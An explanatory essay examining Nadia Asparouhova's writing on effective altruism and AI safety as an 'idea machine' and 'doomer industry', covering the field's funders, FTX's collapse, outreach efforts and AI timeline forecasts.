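# Nadia Asparouhova on AI safety as an ideological movement and on its funders

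## How an ideology becomes an organised effort: the "idea machine"

Nadia Asparouhova is an independent researcher and writer who treats the technology industry as a culture, with its own subcultures, values and donors. Early in her career she spent five years on open source software, the freely shared code on which much of the internet runs, publishing under the name Nadia Eghbal. In *Roads and Bridges* she argued that such code is public infrastructure that somebody has to maintain, and in the book *Working in Public* she compared its makers with online content creators. She also worked at the code-hosting company GitHub and, according to the show notes of the podcast Idea Machines, was the second employee of the newsletter company Substack. For two years she gave individuals grants of $1,000 to $5,000 with no conditions attached. In March 2022 Emergent Ventures, a grant programme run by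 the economist Tyler Cowen, funded her "to study and write on philanthropy for tech and crypto wealth", according to Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, eighteenth cohort* (2022). Her essays on the ideologies of Silicon Valley came out of that project. She has since turned mostly to other things. Her 2025 newsletter *All the things I've been doing lately* lists the book *Antimemetics*, research on meditation and one more essay on tech politics.

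Asparouhova discusses AI safety in essays and interviews whose main subject is usually something else, most often effective altruism. She has not written a work dedicated to AI safety.

AI safety is the field and community that try to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. Some members do technical research on how to keep AI systems under control, some advise governments, and a growing number campaign. But most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (April 2026).

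Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to help others most. Many of its members concluded that averting an AI catastrophe was among the best things a person could work on, and EA supplied the young field of AI safety with much of its talent and money. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article published by Transformer in the spring of 2026, describes EA and AI safety as "deeply entangled" but not identical. Many of the best-known people in AI safety speak at EA conferences and share EA's donors, and outsiders can hardly tell the two apart.

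### The parts of the machine

In *Idea machines* (May 2022), Asparouhova treated EA as the best available example of what she calls an idea machine, "a network of operators, thinkers, and funders, centered around an ideology", whose purpose is to turn ideas into outcomes. She is not an effective altruist herself. She was interested in EA's infrastructure and wanted to know why other ideologies in tech had so little of it.

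In Asparouhova's account, an idea machine begins with a distinct ideology, which spreads from person to person and attracts a community. Members of the community start producing ideas among themselves and eventually settle on an agenda for putting the ideology into practice. One or more major funders then provide operational skill as well as money.

As members move from talking to doing, they take on different jobs. An operator runs the projects that lead to outcomes, which are "the ultimate purpose of the entire machine". A scene builder sustains the community, develops its agenda and attracts new members. Either may also help found support organisations, which exist to strengthen the machine's values and working habits.

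An idea machine cannot exist without an agenda and a funder. Without an agenda, a community is a group of like-minded people with nothing in particular to do. If it has an agenda but no funder, it cannot carry out its plans. Asparouhova's example is metascience, the study of how to improve science itself, which had a community for years but no money and "languished" until Schmidt Futures and progress studies took it up.

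She used the same list of parts to diagnose three younger efforts:

- Progress studies, which Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison launched in 2019 to study how societies advance, had a philosophy, a community and its first support organisations. It lacked an agenda and, with the exception of a think tank called the Institute for Progress, it lacked projects. Its members could therefore generate ideas without getting many of them into practice.
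- Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, was close to the reverse. It had an agenda, money and excellent infrastructure for turning operators' projects into results, but spent less time on articulating a philosophy or building a community.
- "It's Time to Build", named after a 2020 essay by the investor Marc Andreessen, had an ideology and funding, which it spent through startups. She found no clear agenda, no recognisable community and hardly any scene builders, and expected this to limit its lasting influence on culture.

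These are quick sketches, and she called all of the newer efforts "quite small and toylike". She also applies the term loosely. She counts Schmidt Futures, which is a single organisation, and "It's Time to Build", which lacked about half of the parts on her list. In a footnote she admits that it is hard to say what specifically makes Andreessen's effort an idea machine and not simply a venture capital firm. The model works well as a checklist for finding what an effort lacks, but less well for deciding whether an effort is an idea machine, which matters once the question turns to AI safety.

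For most of the twentieth century, she argues, such efforts were based in large foundations, where paid professionals turned a donor's wishes into programmes. The modern version is a loose network that anyone can join. People with projects and people with money find each other through a shared ideology instead of through a foundation's staff. This reduces overhead and avoids the drift that sets in when professionals manage a dead donor's fortune. It also makes an idea machine less durable, because it lasts only as long as people believe in the ideology.

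### Effective altruism as the worked example

EA has every part of an idea machine. Asparouhova traces its ideology to utilitarianism, the moral theory that judges acts by how much good they do overall, and to rationalism, here meaning a community centred online and devoted to reasoning better. The EA community grew up at Oxford University and on LessWrong, the rationalists' web forum. Organisations then strengthened it. GiveWell evaluates charities, and Oxford's Centre for Effective Altruism housed both 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income. Major donors arrived in the early 2010s and turned the philosophy into a working idea machine.

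EA's agenda consists of cause areas, the problems its members judge most worth their effort. The community does much of the choosing, at EA Global conferences and on the EA Forum.

Asparouhova was most impressed by how EA gets newcomers involved. Someone who asks where to start gets a menu of concrete actions, from giving away a tenth of a salary to working for or founding an organisation in one of the cause areas, so newcomers soon become participants. She mentions the common complaint that EA fails to attract people with operational talent, but still ranks it above every rival. She thinks its preoccupation with measurable results came from the management consultants and bankers who shaped philanthropy in the 1990s, although outsiders associate EA with tech.

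### Cause, movement or machine

Asparouhova distinguishes idea machines from movements and paradigm shifts. A movement pursues a specific outcome and winds down if it succeeds; she gives climate change and YIMBYism, the campaign to build more housing, as examples. People join a movement to deal with a particular problem, whereas an idea machine rests on "a philosophy that transcends the problem itself". A paradigm shift is broader than either. It is a change in norms and attitudes that spreads without leaders when underlying conditions change. Her example is web3, the attempt to rebuild online services on blockchains. An idea machine can also absorb a movement and speed it up.

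The essay does not mention AI safety, so its place in this scheme is an inference. In 2022 the obvious answer was that AI safety was a cause run by EA's machine, since EA's members had picked the problem, its institutions directed people towards it and its donors funded it. Asparouhova's own remarks that year suggest she saw AI safety as even narrower than that. In the December 2022 podcast interview *Nadia Asparouhova*, Patel asked her what tribes would form around AI. She replied that AI safety "gets really constrained to MIRI or something very, very specific". MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, the base of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. She expected other philosophies to form as more people came across the technology, but declined to say which, and called AI "a big mystery box".

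Since then AI safety has acquired most of the parts under its own name. Its operators include ControlAI, a British campaigning nonprofit, and Palisade Research, which studies how AI systems can evade human control. Its scene builders include the Frame Fellowship, which trains video creators to talk about AI. Its outcomes include a pipeline of people into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US federal government, which a decade of grants produced, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Some of its members did not come through EA. John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore, told Transformer that he knew nothing about AI until he came across an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* in 2023. He now runs a nonprofit that explains the risk of extinction to the public.

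AI safety's funding and agenda are still weak. Much of its money comes from donors it shares with EA. The agenda is unsettled because some groups want an immediate halt to work on superintelligent AI, while others mainly want to make people aware that time may be short. Members also disagree about the AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many in the field risk being "too cozy" with them.

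Counting parts cannot settle whether AI safety is an idea machine or a movement, because "It's Time to Build" qualified as an idea machine with so few. Her other criterion, whether a philosophy reaches beyond the problem, is more useful. By that criterion AI safety looks like a movement, since people can object to human extinction without being utilitarians or holding any view on charity. On the best reading of her scheme, AI safety is a movement that EA's idea machine took in, funded and equipped, and that has since built enough of its own organisations to recruit without EA. It fits the movement category badly in one respect, because it has no end point like that of a housing campaign, which can finish when the homes are built. Every more capable system raises the question of control again, so organisations built to answer it could last as long as any idea machine.

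### The "club" prediction

Asparouhova predicted that EA would remain a club community, her term for a group with "high retention of existing members, but limited acquisition of new members", like a circle of hobbyists. She wrote that EA would keep growing but would never become the dominant narrative "because it's so morally opinionated". She did not see this as a fault, since she preferred many groups trying many things to one group that wins everybody over.

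The forecast is hard to refute because it allows for growth, so only a large intake of new members who stay would contradict it. It is about EA, and applying it to AI safety is a further inference. But the two communities overlap so much that AI safety's recent attempts to reach the public are the closest thing to a test.

Until recently, AI safety was a club by choice. Its members worked through researchers, executives and policymakers, partly because they feared that public attention would start a race to build the AI they considered dangerous. Some later regretted this. When 17 prominent AI safety experts were asked about the field's big mistakes in a survey in about 2024, their main complaints were "overly theoretical argumentation" and "being too insular", Transformer reports. Even MIRI, which had long treated mass persuasion as a distraction, now attempts it. Its president, Nate Soares,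 toured with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and spoke at a street protest in March 2026.

Video has brought the biggest audiences. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 together drew just over 8,000 views. A video it paid another YouTube creator to make drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. One video on Species, an AI safety channel with more than 300,000 subscribers, drew 10 million views. It flopped at first, then took off after its maker replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary on the threat from AI, reached 5.8 million views.

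Much of this activity is paid for. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has funded 30 projects through a digital media accelerator launched in 2025. *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is manufacturing our AI anxiety?", 2026), a critical Chinese column in Huxiu, reports that the institute also spent $8 million on advertisements in key US states, including one in which a mother describes her child's suicide. The column also reports that the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder turned down a lobbying firm's offer to pay her to warn that AI will destroy humanity. The firm had already written the script and would not name its client.

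Views are weak evidence against the prediction, because watching a video doesn't make someone a member. The contrast in ControlAI's figures suggests that few people seek the message out, but millions will sit through it when a creator they already follow presents it. Those viewers may not be convinced, and the creator may not be either. Hank Green, the host whose science channel ran the sponsored episode, said he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

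Turning up at a protest takes more effort than watching a video, and far fewer people do it. The "Stop the AI Race" protest outside the AI company Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, by Transformer's account. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people at a September rally beside a large software conference. In October, the organisers of a nationwide protest called for a freeze on rapid AI development, and KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covered its San Francisco leg. The largest reported crowd came on 21 November, when the campaign group PauseAI drew around 1,000 people to demand a moratorium on advanced AI, according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets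 Downing Street Over AI*. Hundreds more marched through London on 5 December, but the environmental group Extinction Rebellion co-organised the march, and the demands included a halt to data centre expansion.

A thousand people is many more than two dozen, but different groups organised these events in different places, so the counts don't show a trend. The prediction has held up so far, because AI safety can pay for a mass audience or reach one that others have built, but it does not yet have a mass membership.

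Her explanation for it fits less well. Moral opinionatedness may keep people out of EA, but hardly anyone needs persuading that extinction would be bad. People in the field describe more ordinary obstacles. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded Palisade Research, told a room of video creators that terms like "mesa-optimizers" mean nothing to outsiders. Others blame years of closed-door work. Her explanation applies only to the order of priorities. AI safety has tended to rank a future catastrophe above harms that people already feel, such as lost jobs or faked sexual images, and most of the public does not share that moral opinion. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public puts existential risk last among its worries about AI.

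People in AI safety disagree about whether to give up that ranking. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that talk of extinction among rich men in San Francisco will not bring people out to protest, and that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. Sherman agrees, and calls such issues "side roads" to the same destination. The commentator Anton Leicht would rather not build a popular movement at all. Leicht thinks the field's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and fears that a badly run campaign would squander both. A coalition that took up everyone's concerns might make AI safety less of a club, but it might also drop extinction, the concern that brought the field together.

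## What she says about the donors

AI safety has no mass membership to fund it, so it depends on a small number of rich donors. Asparouhova has said far more about EA's donors, and about rich technologists in general, than about who funds AI safety.

An idea machine's funders supply its money and operating skill. They may start the machine themselves or join an existing community, and some take a closer interest than others. Asparouhova wrote in 2022 that the ideology sometimes catches on and "influences the machine's direction more than the funders themselves".

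Her main example is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. After Tuna read *The Life You Can Save*, the philosopher Peter Singer's utilitarian case for giving, the couple met Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. They gave through their foundation, Good Ventures, and helped set up Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that became one of AI safety's main sources of money.

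Singer's book and GiveWell both existed before the couple's money arrived, which supports her point about ideology but doesn't show who made the decisions afterwards. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Nadia Asparouhova — Tech elites, democracy, open source, & philanthropy* (December 2022), suggested to her that a few people probably decide what gets funded, while the community's discussions mostly build enthusiasm. She didn't dispute this. She had seen little evidence that highly participatory methods work, and she admired the investor Peter Thiel for an influence that is everywhere in tech but hard to define. But if the best funders are that subtle, outsiders can easily mistake a donor's influence for the ideology's.

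### Bankman-Fried and the collapse of FTX

Asparouhova thought that EA was showing signs of stagnation by the late 2010s. Then Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, "breathed new life into the machine". His Future Fund opened in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. She suspected it might grow into its own idea machine, and listed it as "EA (SBF's Version)". That October, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) reported that he planned to give away up to $1 billion by the end of the year.

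The money came quickly. In a June update, FTX Future Fund (2022) counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI received 76 of them, more than any other area, for a total of about $20 million. The largest included $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant on a language model, and $1.5 million for work at Cornell on the theory of aligning AI with human aims. Many others went to individuals. One researcher received $37,500 for work on AI safety, and more than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer projects, mostly in the same field.

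FTX collapsed in November 2022, six months after her essay. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, writing that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). People with personal grants could lose a salary or a place at university. Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, had to drop out, according to Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics* (2023). AI safety was heavily exposed because so many of the fund's AI grants were small grants to individuals.

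Asparouhova discussed the collapse with Patel a month later. She said Moskovitz had funded EA for years without walking away, but Bankman-Fried showed the risk of relying on a single donor, because "the one funder disappears and everything else kind of falls apart". She still expected EA to survive if it lost all its leaders, because it had enough true believers. She did not think communities should last for ever, and would rather see ten or twenty years of very good work than a name attached to a decaying institution.

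In her essay, she had seen the danger as a loss of belief, but the Future Fund ran out of money while belief in the ideology was still strong. She had mentioned the obvious safeguard, an endowment, as one of the advantages of an old-fashioned foundation.

### Foundations and regrantors

Her doubts about foundations come from their history. John D. Rockefeller popularised them in the 1910s, and by mid-century they were powerful enough for Congress to investigate. Rene Wormser, the lawyer who wrote the final report, called them a "cartel" that threatened to direct the country's intellectual life. In 1969 Congress required foundations to report publicly and spend a minimum amount each year, and strictly limited their political activity. Asparouhova argues that these rules made foundations less suitable for idea machines but did not end idea machines themselves. Many tech donors now give through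 ordinary limited liability companies, which can fund businesses and individuals as well as charities.

The Ford Foundation is her example of a donor's wishes getting lost. Henry Ford created it largely for tax reasons, she told Patel, and it passed to a board he would never have chosen. His grandson eventually resigned from the board in frustration.

Regranting is one of the newer methods she prefers. A grantmaker gives budgets to well-connected people in a field, known as scouts or regrantors, and lets them choose who should get the money. The venture capital firm Sequoia had used scouts to find startups since 2009. The FTX Future Fund adopted the idea because "large funders aren't always aware of the best opportunities" (*Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program*, 2022). It gave more than 100 regrantors budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff checked their recommendations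 for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours.

By June the staff thought the experiment was going well. They would not otherwise have known about most of the projects, and they spent less than half as much time per dollar as they did on open calls for applications. But more than half of the regrantors had not made a single grant.

In a report on science funding, Asparouhova (2023) considered the worry that regrantors would fund their friends. She thought the risk no greater than with other grantmakers, since regrantors risk their reputation among their peers with every choice. FTX failed before the report came out, and she added a footnote calling the Future Fund's methods "innovative and worth learning from" but left her conclusions unchanged. That is reasonable, because the exchange's failure doesn't show that the regrantors chose badly.

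Still, regrantors made 168 of the 262 grants but gave out less than a quarter of the money, while 25 grants picked by staff made up more than half. Regrantors had a larger share in AI, where they made 60 of the 76 grants and gave out roughly half of the money. But all of their funding came from the same fortune, so a single bankruptcy could undo grants chosen by a hundred people.

The fund hoped the open call would attract startup founders new to its causes. It received more than 1,700 applications, but most of the promising ones came from people who already worked on those causes or belonged to EA.

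### Generations of wealth

Asparouhova thinks the press pays too much attention to individual billionaires. In a June 2022 podcast with Ben Yeoh, she said that philanthropy moves in "wealth generations". Each new boom creates a cohort of people who got rich in the same way, and they apply what they learned from it to public life. People who made money from startups in the 2010s had seen unknown founders overtake large companies, so they look for talented individuals and distrust institutions. She guessed that the crypto generation would prefer to give people tools for building their own worlds, but thought it was too early to be sure.

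The generation before them made its money in finance and early technology. She associates it with measurement, efficiency and faith in global institutions. She groups EA with that generation, and has called EA "genetically more similar to McKinsey" than to tech. After FTX collapsed, she put Bankman-Fried in the same group.

EA is an awkward case for the theory. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and Bankman-Fried in crypto, yet both funded a movement that she assigns to the financiers. She can keep the theory by sorting donors by outlook instead of by the source of their money, but then the theory no longer predicts much.

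The McKinsey comparison is also dated. It suits GiveWell, which can estimate what a charity achieves per dollar, better than it suits AI safety, where nobody can count the catastrophes that a grant has prevented. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), said in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* (July 2026) that much of the funder's work is now "hits-based giving". This approach follows the model of venture capital, where perhaps one bet in a hundred produces the value of the whole portfolio.

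Her explanation of why the rich turn to public life has held up better. She thinks elites act when they feel their power is under threat, as tech did after the public turned against it in the mid-2010s. Money alone isn't enough, she told Patel, since many Texas oil fortunes stay local. Similarly, she reads Andrew Carnegie's essays on the duty to give as a defence of wealth against people who might otherwise abolish it.

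In 2026 several AI leaders behaved much as she would expect. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and taxes on automated labour, and Elon Musk called for generous federal income payments to everyone. According to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026), the people making such offers knew that the politics of extreme wealth could turn dangerous. Anthropic's head Dario Amodei and his co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". These actions don't show whether the motive was self-protection or conviction, because a billionaire who sincerely feared inequality would make the same pledge.

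### Patrons, and the shortage of idea capital

Asparouhova's most direct remark about AI safety's backers comes in *Tech Strikes Back*, her 2024 essay in The New Atlantis. For years, she wrote, people in tech supported the field from "symbolic goodwill", as a prominent financier might support the arts, without engaging with it seriously. It reassured wealthy entrepreneurs that their industry had a thoughtful side and was more than a way to get rich. That changed after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and the dangers of AI became a public controversy.

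This may well describe the many technologists who approved of AI safety from a distance, but it doesn't fit the donors who mattered most. By Asparouhova's own account, Moskovitz and Tuna helped to build institutions as well as giving money, and the Future Fund made 76 AI grants in about four months. When FTX fell, AI safety may have had hundreds of casual admirers, but it depended on roughly two or three committed donors.

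She had described that position in general terms in 2022. Idea capital, her term for private money available to people with ideas for improving public life, was scarce unless the idea could become a startup. Everyone else had to persuade either EA or Thiel, who between them had "a near-monopoly". Advocates of charter cities, new settlements with their own laws, failed to persuade EA. Thiel's circle took up the idea under the label of seasteading, but it then stalled for years until the progress studies movement adopted it. Because there are so few donors, applicants treat every grant to somebody else as a loss.

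Her remedy is many more funders with different ideas. She argues that philanthropy is a marketplace, and that nobody expects a single startup or news channel to be enough. She thinks EA is wrong to imply that there is one best way to give and that careful people can discover it. She also draws on the scholar Peter Frumkin, who says that giving has expressive value, as a statement of what the donor cares about, as well as instrumental value. Sending money wherever GiveWell recommends gives up the expressive value, and to her it feels much like paying more tax.

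She has a stake in this subject because part of her income comes from such donors. She disclosed that Emergent Ventures, which funded her research, began with $1 million from the Thiel Foundation. Schmidt Futures, another idea machine on her list, supported her report *Early stage funding markets for science*.

The comparison with startups also leaves out the feedback that customers provide. A startup fails if nobody wants its product, but a charity can continue as long as its donor is pleased with it. Berger told the Asterisk audience that much of philanthropy has "painfully weak feedback loops". More funders would mean more experiments, but without a way to tell which had worked, the bad ones could survive alongside the good. Telling them apart is especially hard in AI safety, where the most important outcome may never be observed.

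### Giving as an exercise of power

Many critics think donors' interests set the agenda regardless of what the community believes. This can happen without donors giving orders, because if only two or three people can pay for a project, applicants will learn what those people like and propose it. Asparouhova's own description of scarce idea capital implies the same thing.

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, takes the argument further. He defines big philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence", and says that people in a democracy should scrutinize such power before they feel grateful for it. His example is Bill Gates, who watches a documentary about a school curriculum while exercising and decides to try it out in American schools. Reich also has ideas about education when he exercises, but he doesn't have the money to act on them in the same way. He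 thinks the proper role of donors is to pay for long and risky experiments and then ask the public, through its legislatures, whether to adopt the results.

Asparouhova agrees with him about what philanthropy is. She told Patel that giving is "much more about maintaining control over your own power" than about altruism, but she doesn't mind that. She is not "wealth critical", and she thinks self-made elites will hoard their money unless they have some story about public duty.

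In "Idea machines" she addressed the fear that everyone will become "an e-serf of a billionaire with an agenda". She answered that there are now more rich people, and more kinds of them, so someone with a good idea can go to another donor if the first says no. Some would prefer that the people with ideas were the ones who got rich. She replied that founders and investors are usually different people too, and that each does better by sticking to what they are good at.

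Competition of this kind protects grantees from donors but does nothing for the public, which has no vote on what any of the donors do. Reich's complaint could apply just as much to a hundred billionaires with different agendas.

Berger gave a better answer to Reich in their Asterisk debate. He sees a billionaire's gift as the same kind of act as anyone else's, an attempt to act on a personal idea of a good world. He thinks that demanding a public justification for it leaves too little room for individual freedom. He also pointed out that voters and markets neglect whole groups. People who would benefit from a malaria vaccine have no vote in American elections and too little money to interest drug companies. The same argument would apply to future generations, whom much of AI safety aims to protect.

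Reich accepted that people give to express their values, but asked why the public should subsidise their giving through the tax system. He added that the danger grows as donors move closer to changing public policy. AI safety's donors often fund policy work. The Future Fund, for instance, gave the Federation of American Scientists $1 million for three years of work on skilled immigration and AI policy. Berger's argument is strong for gifts that help people whom politicians ignore, but weaker for gifts that pay for advice on laws everyone else must live under.

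### The AI fortunes of 2026

The philanthropic money tied to OpenAI and Anthropic is a much larger test of Asparouhova's hope for plural funding than FTX was. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) reports that OpenAI's charitable foundation owns 26% of the company, a stake worth about $220 billion in May 2026. Anthropic's founders have made their pledge, and the company matches its employees' donations. In July, Berger put the philanthropic assets tied to the two companies at perhaps $400 billion. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would add the equivalent of five Gates Foundations. He stressed that the figure depends on the share prices of both companies, which are volatile.

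Reich doubted that the money would move so fast. Rich Americans have tended to give 1% or 1.5% of their wealth a year, which on $400 billion would be $4 billion to $6 billion. Advisers are already steering Anthropic employees towards donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on. The OpenAI Foundation has promised to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, less than 0.5% of its stake. But Reich also thought the estimate could prove too low, because donors who expect AI to bring abundance within a decade or two have good reason to spend before then.

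More money may not bring more independent funders. About half of it belongs to a single foundation. Many of the other new donors are busy people in their twenties and thirties who may want others to choose for them. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* predicts they will turn to a few organisations aligned with EA, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving mainly directed Moskovitz and Tuna's money in its early years, but it is now looking for other donors and building the capacity to handle their gifts. Despite his criticism, Reich recommends this arrangement to people who want to give quickly and well without hiring a large staff.

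Berger expects less deference than the critics fear, "well under 50 percent". The OpenAI Foundation will make its own decisions, he said, and in 2025 Coefficient Giving was only about a tenth the size of the Gates Foundation. He has a reason to play down his organisation's power, and Coefficient Giving also helps to fund Asterisk, which hosted the debate. His estimate covers philanthropy as a whole, but deference is likely to be higher in AI safety, where few other grantmakers have the experience to advise a newcomer.

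Asparouhova's theory of wealth generations gives a further reason for doubt. In 2022 she expected variety because fortunes were coming from many sources. The new money comes from one industry, and largely from two companies, so by her theory the donors should think alike, however many there are.

For AI safety, the source of the money matters as much as the number of donors. The money will be worth most if OpenAI and Anthropic prosper, but some of the field's campaigners want to stop those companies from building more powerful systems. An Anthropic shareholder can comfortably fund technical research that makes AI easier to control, but would need unusual detachment to fund a campaign to halt the company's work. Groups that want a moratorium may therefore still have to find other donors.

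## AI safety as a "doomer industry": how a feared disaster attracts talent

Donors pay for much of AI safety, but Asparouhova has a separate explanation of why talented people want to work on it. She gave it in an addendum to *Mapping out the tribes of climate* (2022), an essay about people who work on climate change. Many of her peers in tech were moving into climate work, and she wondered why homelessness, global poverty and cancer did not attract them in the same way.

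Asparouhova knew a little about climate before she wrote *Understanding climate as tribes, not a social cause*. In her cover note to the essay, she mentions a degree in environmental science and a first year of work with endowments that invested in climate projects. She spent two months on blog posts, articles, tweets, podcasts and interviews, and took over 80,000 words of notes. She paid more attention to how people talked about their goals and motives than to the technical arguments. She then tested her categories in a handful of conversations with people in the field.

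Public interviews work well for learning how people describe their work, but less well for learning why they chose it, since few people give unflattering reasons publicly. Asparouhova also has much less evidence on AI safety. She compared the two fields' "digital fingerprints", meaning their forums, blog posts and institutional work, but she mentions no conversations with anyone in AI safety.

### Three features

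Asparouhova defines a doomer industry as "the talent ecosystem that forms around a perceived civilizational threat", a threat that people feel they must put ahead of anything else. Besides climate and AI safety, her examples are biosecurity, global catastrophic risk, misinformation, population decline and, for an earlier generation, overpopulation. She thinks such subjects preoccupy people in a way that global poverty and education do not.

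People in a doomer industry believe in a disaster that would affect every part of life but is unspecific and has no clear date. This belief makes a career easy to justify, because nobody can blame a person for wanting to save the world. Asparouhova's main example from AI safety is a post that Yudkowsky published for April Fools' Day 2022, which she took as only half a joke. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, the task of making AI systems do what people intend, and that MIRI would now help humanity "die with slightly more dignity". She contrasted this with a comment by a LessWrong user called mukashi, who thought extinction by AI was a real possibility but objected that others treated it as settled and made "bizarrely precise" predictions.

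These quotations show that people in AI safety disagreed about how likely the disaster was, but they don't show that the disaster was vague. In fact, mukashi complained that others described it in too much detail.

Asparouhova argues that a doomer industry also attracts talent because it is closely related to a profitable business. Most causes, she says, struggle to recruit because they pay badly and depend on a limited set of philanthropic donors. In a doomer industry, some people can earn a good salary, and others join for the "second act" of their careers after making their money in the related business. She says this is true of climate, AI safety and misinformation, but gives no figures for AI safety.

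Finally, a doomer industry gives people plenty to think and argue about. Work on climate draws on climatology, agriculture, materials science and other disciplines. AI safety had LessWrong and the research groups Google Brain and OpenAI. Journalists like such subjects because nobody can check the prediction yet and somebody may get very rich. Their coverage brings in more talent and money.

She built this list from two fields that had already attracted many people, so she could not tell whether other fields had the same features but failed to attract people. Nuclear war would have been a useful comparison, because it threatens everybody and scholars have written about it for decades, but she does not include it.

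### Testing the business explanation

In 2022, AI safety didn't fit the business part of her description well, because it depended on a few philanthropists, as she says ordinary causes do. It fits better now that AI companies employ safety researchers and investors back startups in the field. One of these startups, Goodfire, raised $50 million in 2025 to study what happens inside neural networks.

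Many people enter AI safety through fellowships, short programmes that combine funding with mentoring. What they do next partly tests whether business attracts them. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay (2026) reviewed more than 600 profiles of people who had taken part in nine such programmes. In a comment under the post, Clay estimated that about 4.5% of them worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. The share would probably be much higher if people were using the fellowships to get well-paid jobs building AI.

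But Clay's estimate leaves out the companies' safety teams, which matter most to Asparouhova's argument because their members work on the feared disaster and earn a commercial salary. It also misses anyone who made money in tech and then joined AI safety directly. Just over a tenth of the alumni went on to another fellowship, which suggests that permanent jobs were not available to everyone. The data make it unlikely that AI safety is mainly a route into the rest of the AI business, but they can't show how many people would have joined AI safety if that business did not exist.

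### The thirty-year disaster

Asparouhova noticed that people placed both the climate disaster and the AI disaster roughly thirty years away, although the two should be unrelated. She thought a ten-year forecast would raise doubts and require immediate action, while fifty years would feel too distant to matter. Nobody can predict well thirty years ahead, but a disaster then would still affect every working adult.

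Some of the best-known forecasts in AI safety are now much shorter than the ten years she thought too soon. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, published the detailed scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group judged that real progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

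These dates assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. In the group's model, an automated coder speeds up the research that leads to much more powerful systems, though it would not be a catastrophe in itself.

Experts outside AI safety tend to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to take longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made that April and May by a panel that included computer scientists, economists and policy researchers. It defines AGI as AI that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, and superforecasters,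 who have a strong record of prediction, expected it in 2047.

Those dates leave out the one-in-five chance that AGI does not come this century. A rough interpolation that includes it gives a 50% chance of AGI by the late 2050s, about 30 years away. Her figure therefore still matches the panel's forecast quite well, but not those of the forecasters who have done most to spread alarm.

If ten years were too soon for a feared disaster to attract talent, short forecasts should have put recruits off. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field grew from the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Technical staff doubled to 600, and non-technical staff grew from 100 to 500. During the first two of those years, forecasters generally moved their predicted dates for AGI closer, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026).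 The growth shows that the field could recruit quickly despite short forecasts, but it doesn't prove that the forecasts attracted people, because ChatGPT also brought the field a great deal of publicity in the same period.

The later revisions also count against a purely psychological explanation. Forecasters mostly pushed their dates back in 2025, and everyone in the comparison who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. People who picked a date because it suited recruitment would have no reason to keep changing it as new models came out.

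Asparouhova was right that a near-term forecast lets others show when the forecaster is wrong. The AI Futures Project now publicly grades its predictions in *AI 2027* and admits that some were wrong, including one that China's government would by now have consolidated the country's AI projects.

### Whether the explanation makes the fear less credible

Explaining why people hold a belief does not show that the belief is false. AI may be dangerous even if people join AI safety for companionship, status or a sense of purpose.

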